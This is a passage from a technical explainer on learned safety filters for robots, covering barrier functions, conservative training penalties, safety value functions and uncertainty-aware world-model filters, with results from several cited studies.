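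In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the arm pour 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full until rice came out, so the camera-only filter often gave real spills a low probability. To catch enough of them, it needed a cut-off of 2% predicted spill probability, compared with 24% for the filter with the touch sensor. A higher cut-off would have allowed more harmless pours, but also more spills.

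## Training the safety function to score unfamiliar states low

Subtracting k standard deviations adds caution after the safety function has produced its score. An engineer can instead train the function to score unfamiliar states low, so that the filter needs no standard deviation. One way is to add unfamiliar states to the training data with the label "unsafe". Another is to lower their scores without labelling them, by adding a penalty to the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

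### Barrier functions

Most of these methods train a barrier function, a safety function that a filter can use to correct an action as well as to refuse it. A barrier function B meets three conditions:

1. B(x) is at least 0 for every state in a chosen safe set.
2. B(x) is below 0 for every other state.
3. In every state, some action u satisfies **Ḃ(x, u) + c·B(x) ≥ 0**, where Ḃ is the change in the score per second under that action and c is a positive constant.

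The third condition lets the score fall, but more slowly as it approaches 0. With c = 1, a score of 0.5 may fall by at most 0.5 per second, and a score of 0.1 by at most 0.1 per second. At 0 it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set and always takes actions that meet this condition stays there.

The car's exact score is not a barrier function. When the car is heading straight at the obstacle and is 0.6 m from its centre, the score is 0.11 and falls at 1.2 per second however the car steers, so with c = 1 no action meets the third condition. A barrier function must already be negative in that state, as the car's value function is.

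Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's proposal. For many machines, this is a simple optimisation problem that a computer can solve about 1,000 times a second, according to *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023).

### Hard labels

Castañeda and colleagues start from recordings in which nothing goes wrong, so they have no real examples of unsafe states. They generate some in three steps:

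1. Train a model to imitate the recorded actions. For any state, it gives a probability density over actions.
2. In each recorded state, draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold p.
3. Use a learned model of the machine's motion to predict where each of these actions leads after one time step, and label that state unsafe.

They then train B on a weighted sum of three terms. The notation [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and b is a small positive buffer.

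| Term | Averaged over | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| [b − B(x)]⁺ | Recorded states | Raises any score below b |
| [b + B(x)]⁺ | Generated states | Lowers any score above −b |
| [b − (Ḃ(x, u) + c·B(x))]⁺ | Recorded states and actions | Makes the recorded actions meet the third condition |

The method was tested on two simulated robots that saw only camera images. In the first test, a controller drove straight towards a goal in a room with an obstacle. Without a filter, the robot spent 46.7% of its time in collision or outside the room's limits, and with the barrier function it spent 0.3%. In the second test, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with corners, and the barrier function reduced the car's time in contact with the walls from 81% to 1.6%.

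Castañeda and colleagues also tried two filters that check for unfamiliarity at run time. One required a minimum density under the imitation model. Its strictest setting reduced the collision rates to 2.5% and 8.8%, but it changed the controller's actions much more than the barrier function did. The other limited the disagreement within an ensemble of motion models. It hardly helped, and the collision rates were at least 42.9% and 78.6%.

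This is weaker evidence against run-time margins than it looks. Both filters tried 200 random actions and, if none passed, let the original action through. With the lower-bound label, a filter instead rejects the action when nothing looks safe. The barrier function has no guarantee either, because training enforces its conditions only at separate points.

### When the labels contradict each other

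A generated state can lie very close to a recorded one. Suppose the small car's recordings mostly go straight at some spot, and the time step is 0.05 s. In one step, the sharpest turn changes the heading by only 1.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06 radians, or about 3.6 degrees. The generated "unsafe" state is almost identical to the next recorded state, and another recorded drive may have passed through it safely.

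If a state is labelled safe and unsafe equally often, the first two loss terms push its score in opposite directions. With equal weights, every score between −b and b gives the same total loss, so the labels do not determine whether the state counts as safe. If the unsafe term is weighted 1.2 and the safe term 1, the total loss is lowest at −b, and the filter rejects a state that the car has already crossed safely.

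In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) tested an extreme case. From every safe recorded state, they simulated random actions for one step and labelled all the resulting states unsafe, however common the action. They trained the filter with a medium and a large network and paired it with five main controllers, all learned from recordings. They tested it on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, whose task is to move fast without breaking a speed limit. A violation score of 1 corresponds to 20 time steps over the limit.

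| Main controller | Robot | Cost without filter | Cost, medium network | Cost, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | Swimmer | 1.49 | 6.92 | 6.63 |
| Average of all five | Hopper | 0.74 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| COptiDICE | Swimmer | 1.65 | 13.63 | 15.68 |
| BCQ-L | Swimmer | 2.82 | 10.84 | 11.17 |
| BCQ-L | Hopper | 3.09 | 2.25 | 3.23 |
| BEAR-L | Swimmer | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| BEAR-L | Hopper | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

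On average, the filter made both robots less safe, but it lowered the BEAR-L controller's cost on both, with little change in reward. Tabbara and Sibai write that BCQ-L became much worse, but its cost fell on Hopper with the medium network. Its reward also fell there, from 0.50 to 0.10, so the filter mostly stopped the controller from doing its task.

Extra "unsafe" labels can increase violations, probably because the filter uses the slope of B to decide how to correct an action. Where neighbouring states have opposite labels, the slope is close to random, and the correction can push the robot in the wrong direction. Tabbara and Sibai add that the main controller determines which actions the filter checks, so the same flawed function can work well with one controller and badly with another.

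Later methods choose the labels more selectively. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) covers states just before a recorded collision, when the robot may no longer be able to avoid it. The method labels such a state safe only if the best available action leads to a state that the barrier function scores as safe and a second network classifies as familiar. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe.

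A real wheeled robot trained on 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 when it used a standard barrier function. The labels probably explain only part of this gain, because the new version also differed in other ways, such as rejecting actions at run time if they led to unfamiliar states.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take their labels from a description of the hazard. They use a language model to turn a written safety constraint into a rule that is deliberately too strict, and check the rule against up to 100 real violations. They then simulate possible futures with a learned motion model and keep those that break the rule.

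Adding this step to FISOR, an existing method, lowered the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60 on 17 simulated tasks with all violations removed from the training data. The number of tasks within the safety limit rose from 0 to 15, but the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. These labels avoid some contradictions because they mark states near a known hazard, but for the same reason they may not cover a hazard that nobody described.

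### Raising the estimated risk of untried actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a penalty instead of labels, in an agent that learns by trial and error. Their critic Q(s, a) estimates the probability of failure after taking action a in state s. Higher is worse here, so 1 − Q would be the safety score. Training minimises:

**w · (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the controller's current actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²**

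The squared term moves each estimate towards a target based on what happened next, as in ordinary learning. The term with weight w raises the estimated risk of actions the controller currently favours and lowers the estimated risk of recorded ones. Where the controller repeats the recorded actions, the increase and decrease cancel.

If the critic could adjust its estimate for every action separately, each estimate would end up above or below its target by:

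**w · (share of the controller's current choices / share of the recorded actions − 1)**

If w is 0.05, training raises the estimated risk by 0.10 for an action that makes up 30% of the controller's choices but only 10% of the records. It lowers the estimate by 0.03 for an action that makes up 10% of the choices and 30% of the records. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the controller's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of a single action. For an action that never appears in the data, no recorded outcome stops the estimate from rising.

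To act, the agent draws an action and checks whether its Q is below a cut-off. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest Q. The cut-off becomes stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the allowed limit.

In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks with a limit of 3%, this agent failed less often during training than one whose critic used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. The ensemble agent also came close to zero failures, but later. Both agents needed to experience failures to learn to recognise them.

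Failures stayed above zero even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to 0, though they dropped quickly over roughly the first 500 episodes. The researchers attribute the remaining failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theoretical bound on the failure probability cannot fully account for. While the critic's estimate is still badly wrong, penalizing it does not reliably make it cautious.

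### Scoring unfamiliar states below familiar ones

Tabbara and Sibai's own method, the conservative control barrier function, applies a similar penalty to states. Their recordings include both safe and unsafe states, so the "unsafe" labels are real. They keep the three loss terms of the in-distribution barrier function, using real unsafe states in place of generated ones, and add three more:

| Term | Averaged over | Effect |
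|---|---|---|
| [b + Ḃ(x, u) + c·B(x)]⁺ | Recorded moves into unsafe states | Makes those actions fail the third condition |
| Size of B(x′) − B(x) | Each recorded state x and the next one, x′ | Discourages sudden jumps in the score |
| T · ln Σ exp(B(x′) / T) | Safe recorded states, with the sum over states x′ that random actions would reach | Lowers the scores of the reached states, the highest most |

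The last term makes the safety function cautious. It is a smooth version of the maximum, and T sets how strongly it favours the highest score. Suppose three random actions lead to states that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With T = 0.7, 52% of the downward push goes to the first state, 29% to the second and 19% to the third.

Some of these states will again be close to recorded safe ones, but the conflict does less harm here. In one experiment, the upward push on a safe state that scored below the buffer had a weight of 1, and the downward push from one starting state had a total weight of 0.5, shared among all the states reached. Familiar safe states therefore tend to keep positive scores, while nothing pushes unfamiliar ones back up. Because the penalty has no target value, the engineer has to tune its weight and T to bring unfamiliar states below 0.

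Tabbara and Sibai compared their method with a plain barrier function and with the in-distribution version. The navigation figures below are averages over two controllers that imitate the recordings, and the cost figures are averages over the five controllers used with Swimmer and Hopper.

| Measure | No filter | Plain barrier | In-distribution barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
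| Navigation by position: runs with a collision | 14.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Navigation by position: goal reached | 94.9% | 94.5% | 8.7% | 94.1% |
| Navigation by camera: runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Navigation by camera: goal reached | 95% | 73% | 97% | 90% |
| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 5.10 | 0.59 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.31 |

The conservative barrier had the lowest or joint lowest figure for collisions and cost on every task, and it only slightly reduced average reward on Swimmer and Hopper. The penalty made no difference to collisions on the simplest task, where the plain barrier already prevented them all.

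In the position-based navigation task, the in-distribution barrier almost stopped the robot from reaching its goal. Tabbara and Sibai think this is because the recorded paths lay close together, so the states generated around one path overlapped with safe states on another. In the camera task, the recordings were further apart and the method did better.

Each group found that its own method worked best. For Swimmer and Hopper, Tabbara and Sibai chose the best settings and the best saved versions of each filter. A third group later compared the barriers on a simulated vehicle that moves like the small car and found almost no difference. The vehicle stayed safe in 92.9% of runs with the in-distribution barrier, 93.6% with the conservative barrier and 92.5% with a plain one.

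### Avoiding unfamiliar actions in training

That comparison comes from *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), whose own barrier function kept the vehicle safe in 98.3% of runs. Its training avoids scoring any action that is absent from the data, instead of generating unsafe states and penalising them.

Ideally, a state's score would depend on the best action available there, but finding that action means scoring actions nobody has tried. V-OCBF uses only the recorded next state x′. If ℓ(x) is the score of the current state alone, such as the car's distance from the obstacle's edge, the target for B(x) is:

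**(1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min(ℓ(x), B(x′))**

The discount factor γ is just below 1, so the target is close to the lower of the current score and the score of the next state. Fitting B to the average target would give a state a low score whenever the recorded driver often acted badly there. V-OCBF therefore uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. At an expectile level of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

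Suppose the recordings contain three visits to nearly the same spot. The car turned away early on the first visit, late on the second and not at all on the third, and the targets are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 respectively. Their average is 0.13, but their 0.9 expectile is 0.40, which is much closer to the 0.5 from the best recorded action.

This goes wrong when a good outcome came from luck rather than a good action. In the predictable vehicle simulation, safety was highest at a level of 0.99. On Hopper, whose recordings were less predictable, raising the level from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the average cost from 0 to 0.27 and lowered the reward from 770 to 527.

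The expectile accounts for less than half of V-OCBF's advantage over the other barriers. With the level set to 0.5, which gives the ordinary average, the vehicle still stayed safe in 96.5% of runs. It seems to matter more that V-OCBF also uses what happened after each state, while the other methods label each state by itself. Avoiding untried actions helped too. When Tayal and colleagues trained a similar function using a learned motion model, the vehicle stayed safe in 94.6% of runs.

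However, V-OCBF's loss has no term for states outside the data, so their scores are still extrapolations. At run time, the filter also uses a learned motion model and can choose an action that no recording contains. Tayal and colleagues say that the barrier is not formally verified and that its guarantees remain empirical.

### Compared with a margin at run time

| | Run-time margin | Hard labels | Soft penalty | V-OCBF |
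|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Multiplier k | Density threshold p | Penalty weight | Expectile level |
| Retraining to change it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation at run time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stored numbers separate hazard from unfamiliarity | Yes, if the log keeps mean and standard deviation | No | No | No |

After training a safety function to score unfamiliar states low, an engineer can still calibrate the threshold h, but moving h affects familiar and unfamiliar states alike. If the filter rejects too many harmless unfamiliar states, only retraining changes that directly.

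The training methods save computation at run time by doing without a standard deviation, but they depend on other models. An error in the motion model or the imitation model puts labels or penalties in the wrong places, and the error does not show in the final score. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) argues that methods of this kind also need recorded actions, cannot learn during operation and rely on an unsafe set specified in advance. This criticism is too broad, because the method of Castañeda and colleagues needs only safe recordings, and the safety critic learns during operation.

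To audit the safety function, the engineer can train a second copy without the penalty or the generated labels. If the second copy gives a state 0.6 and the original gives it −0.2, the negative score probably came from the penalty or the generated labels. With hard labels, the engineer can also list the generated states and count how many lie close to recorded safe ones, which helps find possible contradictions between labels before the robot moves.

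The generated states lie only one step from the data, which is 5 cm for the small car with a time step of 0.05 s. Their low scores form a boundary around the data. If the boundary has no gaps, a car that starts inside it never reaches the second obstacle, whatever score the function gives that obstacle. But a state can become unfamiliar without the car crossing the boundary, for example when someone leaves a box on a familiar floor.

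Yu and colleagues saw something similar with their wheeled robot. Its remaining failures all followed pedestrian movements unlike those in the training data, even though it also checked for unfamiliar states at run time. A safety function trained to score unfamiliar states low is therefore worth testing with changes in the surroundings as well as with unusual actions by the robot. An engineer who trains several barrier functions can also subtract a margin based on how much they disagree, and adjust k without retraining.

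## Carrying the unsafe label back through time

A margin on each state's own score does not account for where the system is heading. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, illustrates the problem with a drone flying towards a tree. If the drone only checks whether its next step is safe, it flies straight on until it is too close to turn. Kang calls such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is safe in itself but every action from it ends in an unsafe state. Similarly, a car approaching unfamiliar ground may be moving too fast to stay off it by the time its next state is labelled "unsafe".

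The safety value function gives each state the worst score the system will meet from there on if it acts as well as it can. If an engineer computes these values from lower bounds instead of mean scores, they account for unfamiliar states ahead as well as known hazards.

### The safety Bellman equation

Let ℓ(x) be the score of state x by itself, and let f(x, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in x. The value function V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

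**V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }**

The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the lower of the present score and the best achievable future score. A low score therefore passes back to every state from which the system cannot avoid it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later rewards can offset a crash, but here nothing after the crash can raise the minimum.

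To solve the equation, a computer starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values stop changing. Each application is called a backup.

Suppose a robot drives through a corridor of six cells into a familiar room, and its training data cover every cell except cell 5. All six cells have a mean score of 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.1 in the familiar cells and 0.6 in cell 5, so with k = 3 the lower bounds are 0.7 and −0.8. At full speed the robot needs two cells to stop, because it slows down while moving into the next cell and comes to rest in the one after. The table gives the value of each cell for a robot at full speed.

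| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (lower bound) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| After one backup | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| After two backups | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| After three or more | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

Cell 4 becomes unsafe first, because the robot enters cell 5 whether it brakes or not. Cell 3 becomes unsafe next, because a robot that brakes there stops in cell 5. From cell 2 the robot can still stop in cell 4, so the filter has to make it brake in cell 2.

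These labels depend on the robot's speed as well as its position. A robot that has already slowed down is safe in cell 3, and a stationary one is safe in cell 4. A false alarm also makes more labels wrong at higher speeds. If cell 5 is in fact harmless, its wrong label has already made two others wrong. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot going twice as fast would need eight cells to stop, and the filter would keep it out of the corridor entirely.

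Kang applies the same equation to unfamiliarity alone, in the Lyapunov density model. It replaces ℓ(x) with the logarithm of the training data's density at a state and action, so it needs no examples of failure. The value is the highest density that the system can stay above from that point on. On several simulated tasks, this worked better than checking the density one step ahead or limiting the variance of an ensemble. Performance still depended on the threshold, and a simulated hopping robot fell over when the required density was too low and stood still when it was too high.

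### What discounting does to the label

When the states are too numerous to list, engineers train a network to approximate V, usually with a discounted version of the equation:

**V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }**

The discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, makes repeated backups converge to a single solution. V-OCBF computed its training target from this equation, using the recorded next state instead of the best one.

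Discounting also weakens warnings from far ahead, which can cause missed hazards. With γ = 0.85, cell 4 of the corridor gets −0.58 and cell 3 gets −0.38, so both are still correctly labelled unsafe. But if the robot needed five cells to stop, the cell five steps before the unfamiliar one should also be unsafe, yet it would get +0.03 and be labelled safe. With γ = 0.9999, the sign stays correct for more than 7,000 steps. Seo and colleagues raised γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training filters for a robot arm.

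### Subtracting the margin once or at every step

In the corridor, the margin enters the equation through ℓ, before the first backup. The minimum then passes the lowest score back without adding the margins, so driving through a hundred slightly uncertain states is penalized no more than driving through one.

If the engineer instead subtracts a margin from V(f(x, a)) in every backup, the margins add up. Suppose every state has a score of 1.0 and the margin is 0.2. Subtracting it once leaves 0.8, however far ahead the system looks. Subtracting it at each of five backups gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. For a car that makes 20 decisions a second, five backups cover a quarter of a second. After a sixth backup, every state counts as unsafe, including those in the middle of the training data. Discounting does not prevent this. With γ = 0.9999, the values would eventually settle near −2,000.

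Engineers can count the uncertainty margin more than once without noticing. Suppose they train five value networks on a shared target, the mean of the five networks' values minus k standard deviations. Each backup then subtracts a margin from a value that already includes the margins of later steps. They can avoid this by training each network on its own target and subtracting the margin only when the filter uses the score.

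Repeated caution is justified when errors accumulate, for example when each predicted step might put the car a little closer to the obstacle than expected. But the car measures its position at every step and can steer back, which a fixed subtraction does not account for.

### Putting the margin on the dynamics

An older approach allows for corrections by applying the margin to the model of how the system moves. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start with a simple physical model and treat everything it leaves out as an unknown disturbance d, which depends on the state. They measure d as the difference between the observed acceleration and the model's prediction, and fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This gives a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and therefore a range:

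**D(x) = [ d̄(x) − z·σ(x), d̄(x) + z·σ(x) ]**

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% chance that a single disturbance lies in its range. The range extends in both directions because either can be harmful, as when a drone near the floor is pushed down or one near the ceiling is pushed up.

The value function then assumes the worst disturbance in the range at every moment. In discrete steps, the equation becomes:

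**V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over a of min over d in D(x) of V(f(x, a, d)) }**

Suppose a drone is descending at 2 m/s, and full thrust would slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 2² / (2 × 5) = 0.40 m to stop. If an unmodelled force might push it down at 1.5 m/s², it needs 2² / (2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m, so the filter has to intervene 17 cm higher. A hovering drone stays safe however many steps the calculation covers, because its thrust can cancel that force. If a margin were subtracted at every backup instead, hovering would eventually count as unsafe too.

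A wide range of possible disturbances can still leave no safe states. If the possible push exceeded 5 m/s², the drone could not be guaranteed to stay in the air, and the safe set would be empty. Fisac and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of the chosen probability that the range contains the true disturbance. A probability near 100% may leave a small or empty safe set, while a low one gives the drone more freedom but makes the true disturbance more likely to fall outside the range.

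The 95% applies to each state separately, so the range will probably be wrong somewhere. For any number between 0 and the drone's current value of V, the states where V equals that number form a boundary that the drone has to cross before it can reach a failure. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the range is correct everywhere on one such boundary, the fallback controller can keep the drone inside it, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. Calculating the probability that the range is correct on a whole boundary is difficult, because the numerical methods they considered could handle only about 25 states at once. In their experiments they used a weaker test, which switches to the fallback controller when recent measurements make the range implausible at the current state.

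The tests used small drones learning to fly up and down in a room 2.8 m high. In the first experiment, the range was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere and the learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so the drone immediately fell. The fallback applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. After about a minute the drone was roughly following its target path, and it never crashed.

In the second experiment, the drone replaced this fixed range with one learned from its own flight. After 10 seconds of data, the Gaussian process produced too narrow a range and too large a safe set. The drone then measured disturbances close to the edge of the range, and the plausibility test kept it away from the floor. Recalculating with 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size. A 95% range from a Gaussian process can therefore be too narrow when data are scarce.

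In the third, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone had never encountered the fan, and without the plausibility test it hit the ground repeatedly, even though its filter assumed disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. When the test was added, the drone stayed out of the airflow.

### Ensemble bounds on the dynamics

In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) do the same without a physical model. They train five networks to predict how the system moves, use the average prediction as the model, and let the disturbance vary by up to three standard deviations of the networks' outputs in each direction.

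Their networks predict separately how the system drifts by itself and how strongly it responds to the controller. Uncertainty about the response matters only when the controller acts, and it matters more for larger actions. If a motor's effect is so uncertain that pushing either way might make things worse, the calculated fallback does nothing. Treating the uncertainty as independent of the action would count it even when the controller does nothing, and in their tests this produced a smaller safe set.

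In simulation, the networks were trained on 300 samples from a pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. The safe set calculated from the average alone included some unsafe states. With the ensemble's range, the whole calculated set lay inside the true one. A constant range, set by conformal calibration on 5,000 samples, had to be wide enough for the states where the model was worst, and it left no safe states. A standard deviation that varies between states concentrates the caution where the model is poor.

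Wang and colleagues then tested a small wheeled robot that carried a load on top and had to stay inside a rectangle. The filter based on the average drove the robot out of the rectangle from two starting states that it had labelled safe. The filter that used the ensemble's range kept the robot inside from two nearby starting states. Four runs are weak evidence, and they say that the ensemble's range may not match the model's real errors.

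### Latent safety filters

The calculations for the drone and the wheeled robot covered the whole state space, which is feasible with two or four state variables. A camera image has far too many variables for this, so Nakamura and colleagues solve the discounted equation approximately, using reinforcement learning inside a world model. A classifier trained on labelled images provides ℓ, the world model predicts what each action leads to, and a network learns V from those predictions. The result is called a latent safety filter because it works on the world model's latent state.

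In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks were lying flat, but the value function had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip and the arm could no longer stop them from falling.

Across 50 starting positions, this filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and the arm finished every run that did not fail. A filter based on the estimated probability of failure was harder to tune. When Nakamura and colleagues lowered its cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05, failures fell only from 28% to 22%, while unfinished runs rose from 4% to 70%. On a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the latent filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%.

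Errors in the world model carry over into the value function. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which the small car only went straight or turned left, the filter labelled states unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. These errors were false alarms, but a world model that wrongly predicts a safe outcome can cause the filter to miss hazards.

### UNISafe

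In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but its training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the world model simulates the car driving in, it predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe. The value function then treats the rectangle as a way out of danger. The Bellman equation makes this worse because it always takes the action with the highest value, which favours actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

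Their method, UNISafe, adds the world model's uncertainty u to the state as an extra variable. A separate ensemble predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action, with ten networks for the car and five for a robot arm. The uncertainty is the networks' disagreement:

**u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions**

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is 0, so randomness that all the networks predict alike does not increase u. The method uses a form of entropy that can be calculated exactly for normal distributions.

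UNISafe then combines two reasons for calling a state unsafe into one score:

**combined score = min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }**

Here z is the latent, ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The score is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. If κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the classifier's score is 0.7, a disagreement of 0.2 gives a combined score of 0.3, and a disagreement of 0.9 gives −0.4. The Bellman equation carries the −0.4 back through time as it did the −0.8 from cell 5. The uncertainty does not compound, because it enters through a minimum.

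During operation, UNISafe switches to the fallback if the proposed action has a disagreement above ε or leads to a state whose value is too low. In an extended version, the robot halts and waits for a person if the fallback's action is too uncertain. Halting is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but not for a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

### Moving the cut-off by 0.3

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on held-out familiar recordings. To test it, they trained a car on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the unsafe area, so the filter had to infer the whole area from disagreement. They compared the filter's labels with the exact value function, then repeated the test with ε raised and lowered by 0.3.

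Seo and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a missed hazard in these results, but a false alarm when they explain the calibration. The table uses "missed hazard" and "false alarm" instead. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states labelled safe and the share of unsafe states labelled unsafe.

| Uncertainty measure | Hazards missed | Safe states refused | Balanced accuracy |
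|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement, calibrated ε | 4.9% | 6.9% | 94.1% |
| The same, ε raised by 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% | 71.2% |
| The same, ε lowered by 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% | 90.9% |
| "Total uncertainty" | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Density of latent and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 92.9% |
| Density of latent alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 77.8% |

Setting ε too low roughly doubled the false alarms, while setting it too high multiplied the missed hazards by eleven. If no state in the unsafe area exceeds the cut-off, the Bellman equation has no unsafe label to carry back, so the states leading to the area are also labelled safe. An engineer who is unsure of ε should therefore choose a lower value, at least where refusing an action is safe.

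The last row shows why UNISafe checks a move and not just its predicted result. Once the imagined car has jumped to a safe place, its latent looks familiar, so a density check on the latent alone does not flag it. Seo and colleagues write that this check often mistakes familiar safe states for unfamiliar ones, but in their figures it raises almost no false alarms and misses 44% of hazards.

The advantage over "total uncertainty" is small. Seo and colleagues criticise that measure for including aleatoric uncertainty, but they calculate it as the variance of the networks' mean predictions, which is the epistemic term in the law of total variance. It can still reflect randomness in the outcomes, because networks trained on noisy data learn to predict slightly different means.

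### When the data contain few failures

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data were 1,000 expert drives that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. A latent filter without the uncertainty term missed 30% of hazards, and UNISafe missed 5%. From 181 difficult starts, where the car faced the obstacle but could still avoid it, the fallback without uncertainty kept the car safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's. Over all the starts from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the two rates were nearly equal, at 98% and 97%.

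The uncertainty term helped most when the data included few examples of failure. With no random drives, balanced accuracy was 84% with the term and 50%, no better than guessing, without it. With 500 random drives, both filters reached 97%.

For this task, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position from the simulator to switch off the uncertainty penalty whenever the car was more than 1 m from the centre along either axis. They knew the space outside was empty and did not want the filter to penalise the car for escaping into it. A real robot rarely knows this, so the result does not show how many false alarms the penalty would cause at the edge of the data.

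### Block plucking

The block-pulling task better shows the drawbacks of using UNISafe in practice. The table compares UNISafe's results with those of other filters over 1,000 starting positions. CQL and COMBO are reinforcement learning methods whose conservative losses lower the scores of untried actions during training, without estimating uncertainty. CQL learns only from recorded moves, while COMBO also uses imagined ones.

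| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe had the most successes. Seo and colleagues say it also had the lowest failure rate, but the rate for the version with total uncertainty was two percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance over 1,000 runs. That version also left 20 percentage points more of its runs unfinished, which is too large a difference to be chance. Taking the figures at face value, total uncertainty is the better choice only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run.

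COMBO did worst. It overrode more than half of the arm's actions, with many false alarms, and the stack still failed as often as with no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that a conservative loss shifts all the learned values, so 0 no longer marks the edge of safety. They had to use calibration data to find a new cut-off for these methods. Tabbara and Sibai had better results with a similar penalty, but mostly on tasks with simple state variables. Both groups were testing their own method against others.

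The performance of the filter without uncertainty also depended heavily on the main controller. When the controller had been trained to imitate 200 safe recordings, it failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with this filter, probably because the filter's fallback relied on wrong predictions. UNISafe reduced failures to 15%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. When Seo and colleagues also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the same controller failed in 58% of runs without a filter, 62% with the filter without uncertainty, and 31% with UNISafe.

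They also tried penalising uncertainty in the main controller's own training, by subtracting half the disagreement from its reward at each step. The controller still failed in 63% of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but not a low score in the safety Bellman equation.

### The Jenga robot

The researchers used a real robot arm to replay the commands from 50 recordings of Jenga games in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the uncertainty-blind filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They gave the uncertainty-blind filter a stricter threshold, 0.2 compared with 0.05 for UNISafe, to compensate for its inflated scores. UNISafe overrode 19% of the commands, while the other filter overrode 8%.

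Every replay was of a known failure, so this test measures missed hazards but not false alarms. The replayed commands also don't change in response to what the filter has just done, as a human player's would. The tower's layout was nearly the same in every recording. The filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, and halted when the scene looked very different.

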